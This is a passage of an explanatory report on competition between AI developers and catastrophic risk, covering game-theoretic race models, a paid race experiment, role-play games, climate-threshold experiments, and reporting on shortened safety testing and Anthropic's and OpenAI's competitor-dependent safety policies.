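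In the resulting scenario, racing laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without a prize for speed, they take 55 months and the chance is 12%. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper chooses κ so that racing laboratories go at that speed, which is partly why the prize looks important. The share of the added risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order in which the effects are removed. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared-harm effect closes only 39%. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

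How the two forces reinforce each other depends less on these values. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm needs only a third as much reward to justify the same risk, so ignoring harm to others makes it more willing to take risks for any prize. In this scenario, one laboratory does limited good by acting carefully alone. If it slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a rule binding all three would bring.

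*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

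Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, the others should slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, however, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing only if the prize is large compared with what each firm would keep anyway, and otherwise they speed up. These models therefore leave open whether one laboratory's caution would make others more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that competing firms could, in some cases, become safer without slowing down. More resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence closer, but in a market with few firms they can also reduce the risk, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its development.

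### Release now or test first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents the only one of these economic models in which firms choose whether to test. Two firms each have a product that might be unsafe. A firm can release its product in the first of two periods, learn from experience whether it does harm, and withdraw it if it does. Or it can spend the first period testing and release the product in the second if the test finds no problem. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later.

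Suppose there is a 20% chance that the products are unsafe, and that they are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The test finds every flaw. A monopoly over a safe product earns 1 per period, and causing the harm costs 5 in liability. If both firms release early, they share the profit or the liability equally. An untested release loses 0.2 on average in its first period, so two firms acting together would test. These numbers are invented, but Choi and colleagues' formulas give the following expected profits for one firm:

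| First firm's later market share | Both test | Releases early, rival tests | Tests, rival releases early | Both release early | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Both test |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Both test or both release early |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.30 | Both release early |

When the first firm to release keeps 80%, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip the test, even though it never makes a mistake, and earn less than if both had used it. When the first firm keeps 70%, each firm tests if it expects the other to test and rushes if it expects the other to rush. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in this case to a fear of missing out.

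At 60%, competition does no damage, and the same is true in other cases in the model. If an untested release would be profitable on average, two cooperating firms would also release early, so competition isn't the cause. If the danger is probable enough, neither firm releases early, with or without competition. If tests are poor and the products are similar, each firm may wait in the hope that the other will release first and reveal whether both products are safe. The firms then wait more than would maximise their joint profit, although the public may prefer this if the possible harm is large.

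But similarity can also make a head start more valuable. If one product is safe, a similar one probably is too, so a firm can expect to face a competitor later on. Many AI systems build on the same few underlying models, so this could put real pressure on developers to release early.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The prize for winning is the main reason developers shorten testing in these models. In the short version of *To regulate or not*, a developer that finishes slightly ahead takes the whole prize. Even if cutting corners made a developer only 1% faster, UNSAFE conduct would spread against everyone's interest at disaster risks from 0.01 to 0.67. The dilemma therefore comes more from the winner taking everything than from the time safety takes. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lead is less decisive, and a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals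 wins 55% of the time instead of a third. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value in that model cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

How long a lead would last in the real AI market is uncertain. Choi and colleagues list reasons it might last: an early firm collects data from its users, can use its own models to speed up research, and has customers who find it troublesome to switch. They accept that these effects may be stronger in some uses than in others.

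All these models also assume that safety work slows developers down or uses up resources. That won't be true of every test, and a developer that skips one may lose more time later repairing the damage. *To regulate or not* leaves out the possibility that unsafe conduct, once discovered, makes the race longer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if safety work took half as many points off a team's score, the effect would be the same as doubling the weight of skill. In the two-team case in the paper's table, that would lower the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Making tests faster could then improve safety more than demanding slow ones more strictly.

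Developers may offset part of any safety improvement by doing more capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models what would happen if every laboratory had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The laboratories would raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from customers, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

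Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose any level of safety and still find that competition lowers it, so limiting the choice to SAFE and UNSAFE is a smaller problem than it looks. The two options do exclude compromises, such as releasing an AI system to a few customers while testing continues, which might preserve most of a lead with much less risk.

The rounds model also assumes that every developer races against every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the model on networks where developers compete only with their neighbours. This changed little when every developer had the same number of rivals, but unsafe conduct became much rarer when a few developers had many rivals and most had few. That finding is probably not very reassuring for the most advanced AI, because the handful of companies developing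 it all compete for much the same customers.

The models treat liability and reputation differently. *Racing to the Precipice* includes neither. In the rounds model, a developer that gets caught loses that round's income or, in one variant, income from later rounds too. Neither penalty changes the boundaries in a short race, because the final prize is so much larger. To change them, a penalty would have to put the prize itself at risk. In the release example, raising the liability from 5 to 7 makes both firms test even when the first keeps 80% of the market. Choi and colleagues calculate the liability that would align a single firm's choice with the public interest. This liability rises with the harm, but a firm can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Choi and colleagues also doubt that governments can do much to reduce the advantage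 of being first, and argue that rules based on risk assessment may be needed to prevent premature release.

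## Evidence that competition changes how people and companies treat risk

In the race models, developers know the chance of disaster and choose whatever gives them the best expected payoff. Real people may give the risk less weight or more, and may respond to things the models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race much like the model in *To regulate or not*, which Han had helped to develop.

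### A race between paired players

The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which took them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which took them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier choices, who was ahead and how much risk had built up. The race ran for at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

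The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. Players also earned points each round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had half that chance. The loser of the race faced no such risk. From the paper's formulas, players who never varied their choice could expect these points:

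| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Share of Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 60% and 90%, players chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always chose Safe would earn far more than two who always chose Unsafe.

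The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players facing the 90% maximum to choose Safe more often than players facing 60%. They also expected a player's general willingness to gamble, measured with a choice among six lotteries, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first players had behaved differently from what their model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary table and test results both show this one. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the main regression, which controlled for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in ways other than the risk they faced. For example, about 69% of the 10%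 group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The rules made a little risk very attractive, so players who chose Unsafe were not necessarily ignoring the danger. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other chooses Unsafe once, they finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that one choice carries only a 10% risk, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. As in the race models, much of the pressure to take risks comes from giving the whole prize to whoever is slightly ahead.

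### What players responded to

After their planned tests, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players to find what did predict Unsafe choices. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. In the simpler version of the regression, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then have about a 70% chance of choosing Unsafe.

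That doesn't prove that players were reacting to each other, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In a regression that allowed for this, of the type the researchers had registered in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures show only associations.

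The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Overall, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the full regression, though, this pattern appears clearly only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and even then it was statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

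Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which simulated players imitate those who earn more. Some players always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and others make a first move and then copy their opponent. The model reproduces the broad pattern of the results, but the version that fits best needs a lot of random behaviour, so it adds only modest support for the idea that copying spreads risk-taking.

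The most relevant result for a warning system is that players who knew their maximum risk was 90% behaved the same as players whose maximum was 60%. If developers are like them, news of a greater danger may change little as long as the race itself stays the same. News that a rival has slowed down might change more, because players tended to follow a Safe choice with a Safe one.

This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, in which nobody received a warning. Each player learned one exact risk figure before starting, and it never changed during the race. Someone who learns halfway through that the danger is greater than expected might well react differently. The whole prize was also worth only £2, and players could earn at most £5 on top of their £2 fee.

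The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in earlier contest experiments often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward, but the effect depended on the details of the contest.

The largest difference between the experiment and AI may be that each player's risk was private. Losing to a reckless rival was disappointing but safe. In the 90% group, coming second could even be the better plan. A player who started with Safe and then copied an always-Unsafe rival would stay half a step behind, collect the income from each round and never risk losing it. A laboratory that falls behind a reckless competitor, however, may still be harmed by that competitor's disaster. A shared danger could make players more careful, or each could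 leave the care to others. Testing this requires experiments on shared dangers, such as those by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg.

### Playing at being an AI company

Role-playing games are closer to the real setting but much less controlled. Academics have been developing one called Intelligence Rising since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports that four teams usually play the leaders of governments, such as the United States and China, and of technology companies, such as OpenAI. A game uses cards and dice and takes four to five hours.

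The game's designers wrote in a paper on its lessons that a race usually develops between the companies. Company teams stress safety to governments but often give it lower priority internally. Government teams that believe they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system.

This is weak evidence about what real companies would do. Players have no money, career or life at stake, and they may act as they imagine a technology executive would. They also know the game is about a race for advanced AI, and the designers decide how much speed and safety are worth, so any race that develops partly reflects the designers' expectations. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that the race also depends heavily on who holds power in the United States, so the results may change with the political assumptions.

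The games are more useful for suggesting what to look for. If companies tell governments one thing about safety and do another internally, a government relying on their accounts could think a warning is getting more attention than it is. Investigators could check for this by comparing a company's internal decisions with what it told officials.

### Shorter tests at AI companies

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing its models from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week. One tester said that this was a time for more caution, not less (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in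 ‘reckless’ AI push*).

A week of testing may not be enough to find some dangers. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would probably have missed them, and the clean result would have reassured the company.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's answer. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automating tests had saved time. The Financial Times' sources had also complained that the company tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the models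 it released. OpenAI had also promised to train special versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards misuse, such as making a biological weapon, but reportedly did so only with older and less capable models. It answered this complaint less specifically, saying that no standard required such training and that it followed best practice.

Outside testers have also described having little time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR also tested OpenAI's o3 in what it called "a relatively short time" and with simple tools. METR expected that more effort would bring out higher performance, so its result may have been an underestimate. A developer using that result to set an alert threshold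 would have needed a wider margin.

Short testing periods aren't limited to OpenAI. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that went wrong, and they tend to find only the obvious problems.

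It is therefore well documented that several groups of testers had little time. That testing as a whole became worse is an inference. The six months for GPT-4 and the week for an outside group are not measurements of the same thing, since an outside group's week may be one part of a longer programme. Neither figure includes how many people worked on the tests or how many tests they ran. There are also several reasons besides competition why the time might have become shorter:

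- **Automation.** Software can run in hours what people once did by hand. This helps most with tests that already exist, and less with a new capability that nobody has yet worked out how to test.
- **Earlier testing.** OpenAI gives outside groups early checkpoints, so the last few days before a release may be only the end of the work. The risk is that the finished model can do something the checkpoint couldn't.
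- **Smaller steps between models.** A minor update may need less scrutiny than a model like GPT-4. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest that evaluators need less access for minor updates.

Access can also improve in ways that a count of days doesn't measure. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had the model's unedited reasoning, the final checkpoint and a version without the usual guardrails. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

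The motive for the hurry is the hardest part to establish. The Financial Times' sources attributed it to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. People inside the company are well placed to know, but these sources were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy with the company for other reasons. Records of how many hours experts spent on each model would help settle the question, especially if those hours fell whenever a rival was about to release something.

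### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has openly linked a change in its safety policy to competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards that models would need as they became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. This commitment was an action threshold, set in advance and made public.

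Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

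If two companies in a close race both followed that rule, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to pause, even if both saw the same convincing evidence of danger. The promise would require a company to pause only when pausing was least likely to threaten its position.

The models give some support to Anthropic's reasoning. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three laboratories would bring. This is a good argument for a common rule, but a weaker one for the view of Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", because slowing down alone still brings some improvement.

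Anthropic's statements are good evidence that it wanted the public to see competition as a reason for the change. They are weaker evidence that competition was the main reason, because a company that found its promise inconvenient would also prefer to blame its rivals. The statements also do not establish that Anthropic released any model with weaker safeguards as a result. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), added some scrutiny by providing for published risk reports and outside reviews of them. According to Anthropic, an April revision gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews.

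Anthropic's policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was still there in the July 2026 version. OpenAI revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The revised framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly.

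There is a sensible case for such a clause. If a dangerous system is already available, a second may add little risk, and the more careful company would lose business with little benefit to safety. But that depends on the two systems being dangerous in the same way, and the company judging this would profit from finding that they are. If several companies have similar clauses, one company's lapse could also lower the standard for all of them.

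*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, goes further and treats Anthropic's change as the predictable result of a race. Its second example is OpenAI's "Code Red" of December 2025, when Sam Altman moved resources away from planned products after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. This is evidence that a rival's progress can change a company's priorities within weeks, but not that OpenAI cut any safety work to respond. In Qi's model, two companies release too early because the first to release gets more than half of the market. The model fits both episodes, but so would other explanations, and Qi doesn't test it against them. It predicts that release dates will cluster, which researchers could check, though companies might also release at similar times because they get new chips at similar times.

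Despite competitive pressure, both OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026 after safety problems.

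## When evidence of danger slows a race

A company may suspend its own work after a safety problem and hope to catch up later. Slowing a whole race is harder, because at least two companies have to respond to the same evidence, and each one's best response may depend on what it expects the others to do.

### Two laboratories and one alarm

In the earlier worked example, a laboratory with no rival had an action threshold of 0.19, so it acted when an alarm raised the probability of danger to 0.47.

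Suppose there are now two laboratories with similar models, and both see the alarm. If the danger is real, each suffers 100. A project still costs 15, but it now makes only one of the two systems safer, so it averts 40 of each laboratory's damage, and it takes two projects to avert 80. A laboratory that starts a project while its rival carries on also loses a position in the market worth 30, which the rival gains. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. At a probability of 0.47, one laboratory's expected losses are:

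| | Rival acts | Rival does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory acts** | 24 | 73 |
| **Laboratory does not act** | −2 | 47 |

The −2 is a small expected gain, because a laboratory that lets its rival do the safety work takes 30 from that rival and expects 28 in damage.

The laboratory and its rival are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two bakers. Each loses less by not acting, whatever the other does, so neither acts and each expects to lose 47. If both acted, each would expect to lose only 24.

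A laboratory deciding alone has to give up 45 (the project and the position) to avert a loss of 40. Its action threshold is therefore 45/40, or 1.125, which no probability can reach. Even if the danger were certain, the laboratory would lose 105 by acting alone, compared with 100 if neither laboratory acted. Two laboratories deciding together would each give up 15 to avert a loss of 80, so their joint threshold would still be 0.19, which is low enough for the alarm to justify acting together.

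This can happen even when the position is worth less than 30. If it were worth nothing, the solo threshold would be 15/40, or 0.375, and each laboratory would still respond to the alarm. Once the position is worth more than about 4, the threshold passes 0.47 and the laboratories no longer respond to the alarm. If it is worth more than 25, they don't respond to proof of danger either.

In this example each laboratory chooses once, without seeing what the other does. Real developers make this choice repeatedly over years, and one that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't follow.

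### Firms that can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of race. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safe capability level rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, so firms at full speed eventually exceed it.

Both firms are at risk for as long as the more advanced firm's capability is above the safe level. A pause therefore doesn't remove the risk until the safe level catches up with that capability.

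A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance. Take α as 2, β as 1, *g* as 0.5 and the discount rate *r* as 3, and suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the safe level. These rates are easier to picture if one unit of time is ten years, which makes the discount rate 30% a year. That is a choice made for illustration, not an estimate of the real industry. A firm's profits then grow at these yearly rates:

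| | Rival races | Rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm races** | 10% | 15% |
| **Firm paces** | 0% | 5% |

Two firms that both race get 5 points more growth than two that both pace. In exchange they accept the hazard, so racing together is better for them if the hazard is below 5% a year. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 points of growth, so slowing alone pays only if it avoids a hazard above 10% a year. In the model's own units these two cutoffs are:

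- (1 − *g*) × (α − β) = 0.5
- (1 − *g*) × α = 1

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem uses the cutoffs to divide races into three regions.

- **Below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium.** If two firms were pacing side by side, either could do better by racing forever, whatever the other did in response.
- **From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.** What a firm should do depends on what it expects from its rival.
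- **Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.** A firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The theorem compares two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead either waits for its rival or presses on, whichever benefits it more. Once the firms are even, they advance together along the safe level.

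In the lowest region, racing suits both firms but is still dangerous. At a hazard of 4% a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is about a third, and if the race goes on forever, disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would start pacing at a lower hazard.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example that keeps the same values of α, β, *g* and *r* but uses a hazard that grows with distance from the safe level and is equivalent to a constant 0.9. One firm is at the safe level and slightly ahead. If its rival will pace after catching up, slowing down leads to lasting safety. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down brings a short safe period and the firm loses its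 lead. The firm then gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races even though the difference is only 1.5%.

Pacing can last because breaking it would start a race. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain it if each paces as long as the other does and races forever after any departure. When the hazard is no higher than the upper cutoff, this rule works if each firm earns more from pacing forever than from racing forever. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory that let its rival do the safety work kept its gain of 30, but here a firm that breaks away soon faces a rival at full speed. This depends on the rival noticing the departure, and a delay in noticing makes pacing harder to sustain.

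Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4% a year, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to the safe level. Safety research can therefore make developers more willing to act on a warning, as well as make their systems safer.

### How a race could outlast the evidence

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* uses the term *hysteresis trap* for the failure of sound warnings to slow competitors. Each laboratory sets its action threshold out of reach because it could lose its place in the race by acting, so even a compelling warning brings no joint response. In the simple two-laboratory example, the solo threshold is 1.125, which no evidence can reach.

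Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as present conditions. A thermostat may switch the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees the heating could be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling.

The two-laboratory example has no such memory, but Fudenberg and Koh's middle region could produce it. This is an inference from their theorem, which concerns a hazard that is fixed and known from the start. Suppose instead that new evidence changes the firms' estimate of the hazard several times, and that they treat each estimate as final. Suppose also that they stay with the equilibrium they are in for as long as it remains one. With the numbers above, the firms would behave like this:

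| Latest estimate of the hazard | What the firms do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Race | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| 7% a year | Race | Both are equilibria, and the firms are already racing |
| 11% a year | Pace | Of the two, only pacing is an equilibrium |
| 7% a year | Pace | Both are equilibria, and the firms are already pacing |
| 4% a year | Race | Only racing is an equilibrium |

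Firms that start out racing don't stop until the estimated risk rises above 10%, while firms that are already pacing continue until it falls below 5%. If the estimate rises past 10% and then falls, the firms race the first time it reaches 7% and pace the second time, although the evidence is equally strong.

The distance between the two cutoffs is (1 − *g*) × β. If a rival's progress did a firm no harm, β would be zero, the cutoffs would be the same and there would be no trap. So this version of the trap also comes from the fear of losing ground to a rival.

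The assumption that firms stay in their current equilibrium is important, but the theory does not require it. Between 5% and 10%, both firms prefer pacing, so a joint announcement or a government request might be enough to move them there without new evidence, and neither would then have a reason to leave. In the two-laboratory example, by contrast, each laboratory would gain by breaking a promise to act. If AI developers are in the first kind of race, executives who call for pacing could change what everyone does by changing what everyone expects, but in the second kind they would still have a strong reason to race.

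A long race can also make the trap harder to escape. The cutoffs apply to firms at the safe level, but firms that have raced past it have to wait, in danger, for safety work to catch up. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two tied firms facing a hazard of 7.5% a year would both prefer to wait only if the wait were shorter than about ten months. With a *g* of 0.5, ten months of racing past the safe level would make the wait that long. At 12% a year, they would accept a wait of up to about 22 months. If the wait were longer than about three and a half years, no hazard would be high enough to make them stop, because at a very high hazard they would be so unlikely to survive the wait that they would rather take larger profits while these lasted.

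### The argument that a warning changes nothing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It models the final stage of a race to artificial general intelligence, when two players can each deploy a system and the first to do so takes the prize. If the system turns out to be uncontrollable, both players are ruined.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 10 units to deploy and would do each player 50 units of harm if it went wrong. The prize is worth *V* to the winner and nothing to the loser.

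- A player that deploys first expects 0.8*V* − 10 − 10, where the first 10 is the cost of deployment and the second is the expected harm.
- A player that lets its rival deploy first expects −10, because it suffers the same expected harm.

The expected harm is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when the player compares them. Going first is better whenever 0.8*V* is more than 10, which means *V* is more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only if *V* is more than 25. For prizes worth between 12.5 and 25, which the paper calls the "suicide region", each player would deploy despite expecting a loss, because letting the other go first would be even worse.

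Now suppose that a limited disaster convinces both players that ruin would be twice as bad.

| Value of the prize above which a player... | Ruin costs 50 | Ruin costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| deploys to keep its rival from going first | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| expects to gain from deploying | 25 | 37.5 |
| deploys first if it thinks its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe | 6.25 | 0 |

The warning does not change the decision to deploy, and it widens the suicide region. If a player trusts its own system more than its rival's, the warning speeds up the race, because going first lowers the chance of ruin from 30% to 20%, and that reduction is worth more the worse ruin would be. The paper calls this extra motive to go first a "saviour premium" and cites public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning. Two rivals can each believe their own system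 is safer, though at least one must be wrong.

The cancellation applies to how bad a disaster would be, but less completely to how likely it is. If a warning lowered the chance of a safe system from 80% to 50% for both players, the first threshold in the table would rise from 12.5 to 20. The race would slow a little because the winner would be less likely to enjoy the prize.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also share every disaster, yet greater danger can make them stop. The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether waiting reduces the risk. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe, because if one player holds back, the other deploys a system that is just as likely to go wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm sets the frontier, so it lowers the risk directly by slowing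 down, and its rival may then slow down too.

The paper's comparison with a nuclear standoff shows how much this assumption matters. In a standoff, a player that does not strike first survives if its opponent also holds back, so the harm appears on only one side of the comparison and no longer cancels. With the numbers above, the threshold for striking first would be 25, and would rise to 37.5 if ruin became twice as bad. The two-laboratory example falls between these cases because a laboratory that acted alone averted 40 of the 80 units of damage that two projects could avert. If it averted none, as the suicide-region argument assumes, it would never have a reason to act alone.

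*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also considers a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. It argues that this model describes players who have not yet started to race, and that once they have, each must take the other's acceleration for granted. But that is the point in dispute, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can have reason to stop even when they are already racing.

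The bleaker assumption seems plausible for a final step, when one release decides everything and a rival is only days behind. It fits the preceding years less well, because developers then release one model after another and can see how their competitors respond. The paper also notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning about extinction. That is consistent with its model, but also with Fudenberg and Koh's lowest region, or with executives not believing the warnings.

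### Knowing where the danger begins

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly how far they can safely go, so they can stop at that limit. AI developers don't know where the limit is, and experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this uncertainty could matter more than uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about the climate. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of them binding. Then they all chose at the same time how much to give.

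The game had four versions, each with ten groups. In one, players knew that the threshold was 150 and the loss was €15. In the others, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, or both were uncertain.

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, including all ten that didn't know how large the loss would be. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than promised. When players didn't know the threshold, 16 of 20 groups made the catastrophe certain, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. All 20 suffered it. Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others and then gave about half as much.

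This happens because keeping back one chip does much more damage when the threshold is known. With a known threshold of 150, each player's fair share is 15 chips. If the other nine players give their share, a player who keeps back one €1 chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05 payment, but causes every player to lose €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the group needs 200 chips to be safe. Keeping back one chip still saves €0.95 but raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average. Every player has the same incentive to keep back one chip, and it applies again to the next chip.

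By this reasoning, cooperation should be possible if the uncertain range is no wider than 15.8 chips (€15 divided by €0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Possible threshold | Average cost to a player of keeping back a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
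|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed close to where the theory predicted. When the threshold range was 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the catastrophe still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. When it was 140 to 160, no group avoided it. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and aren't independent confirmation.

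A general warning that some future AI model could be catastrophic would put developers in much the same position as players facing the widest range, because each could reasonably think that its own next step would probably not cause the disaster. A warning that tied the danger to a specific capability, and showed how close current models were to it, would be more like the range of 145 to 155. Each developer that believed the warning would have a reason to think that its own restraint could decide the outcome.

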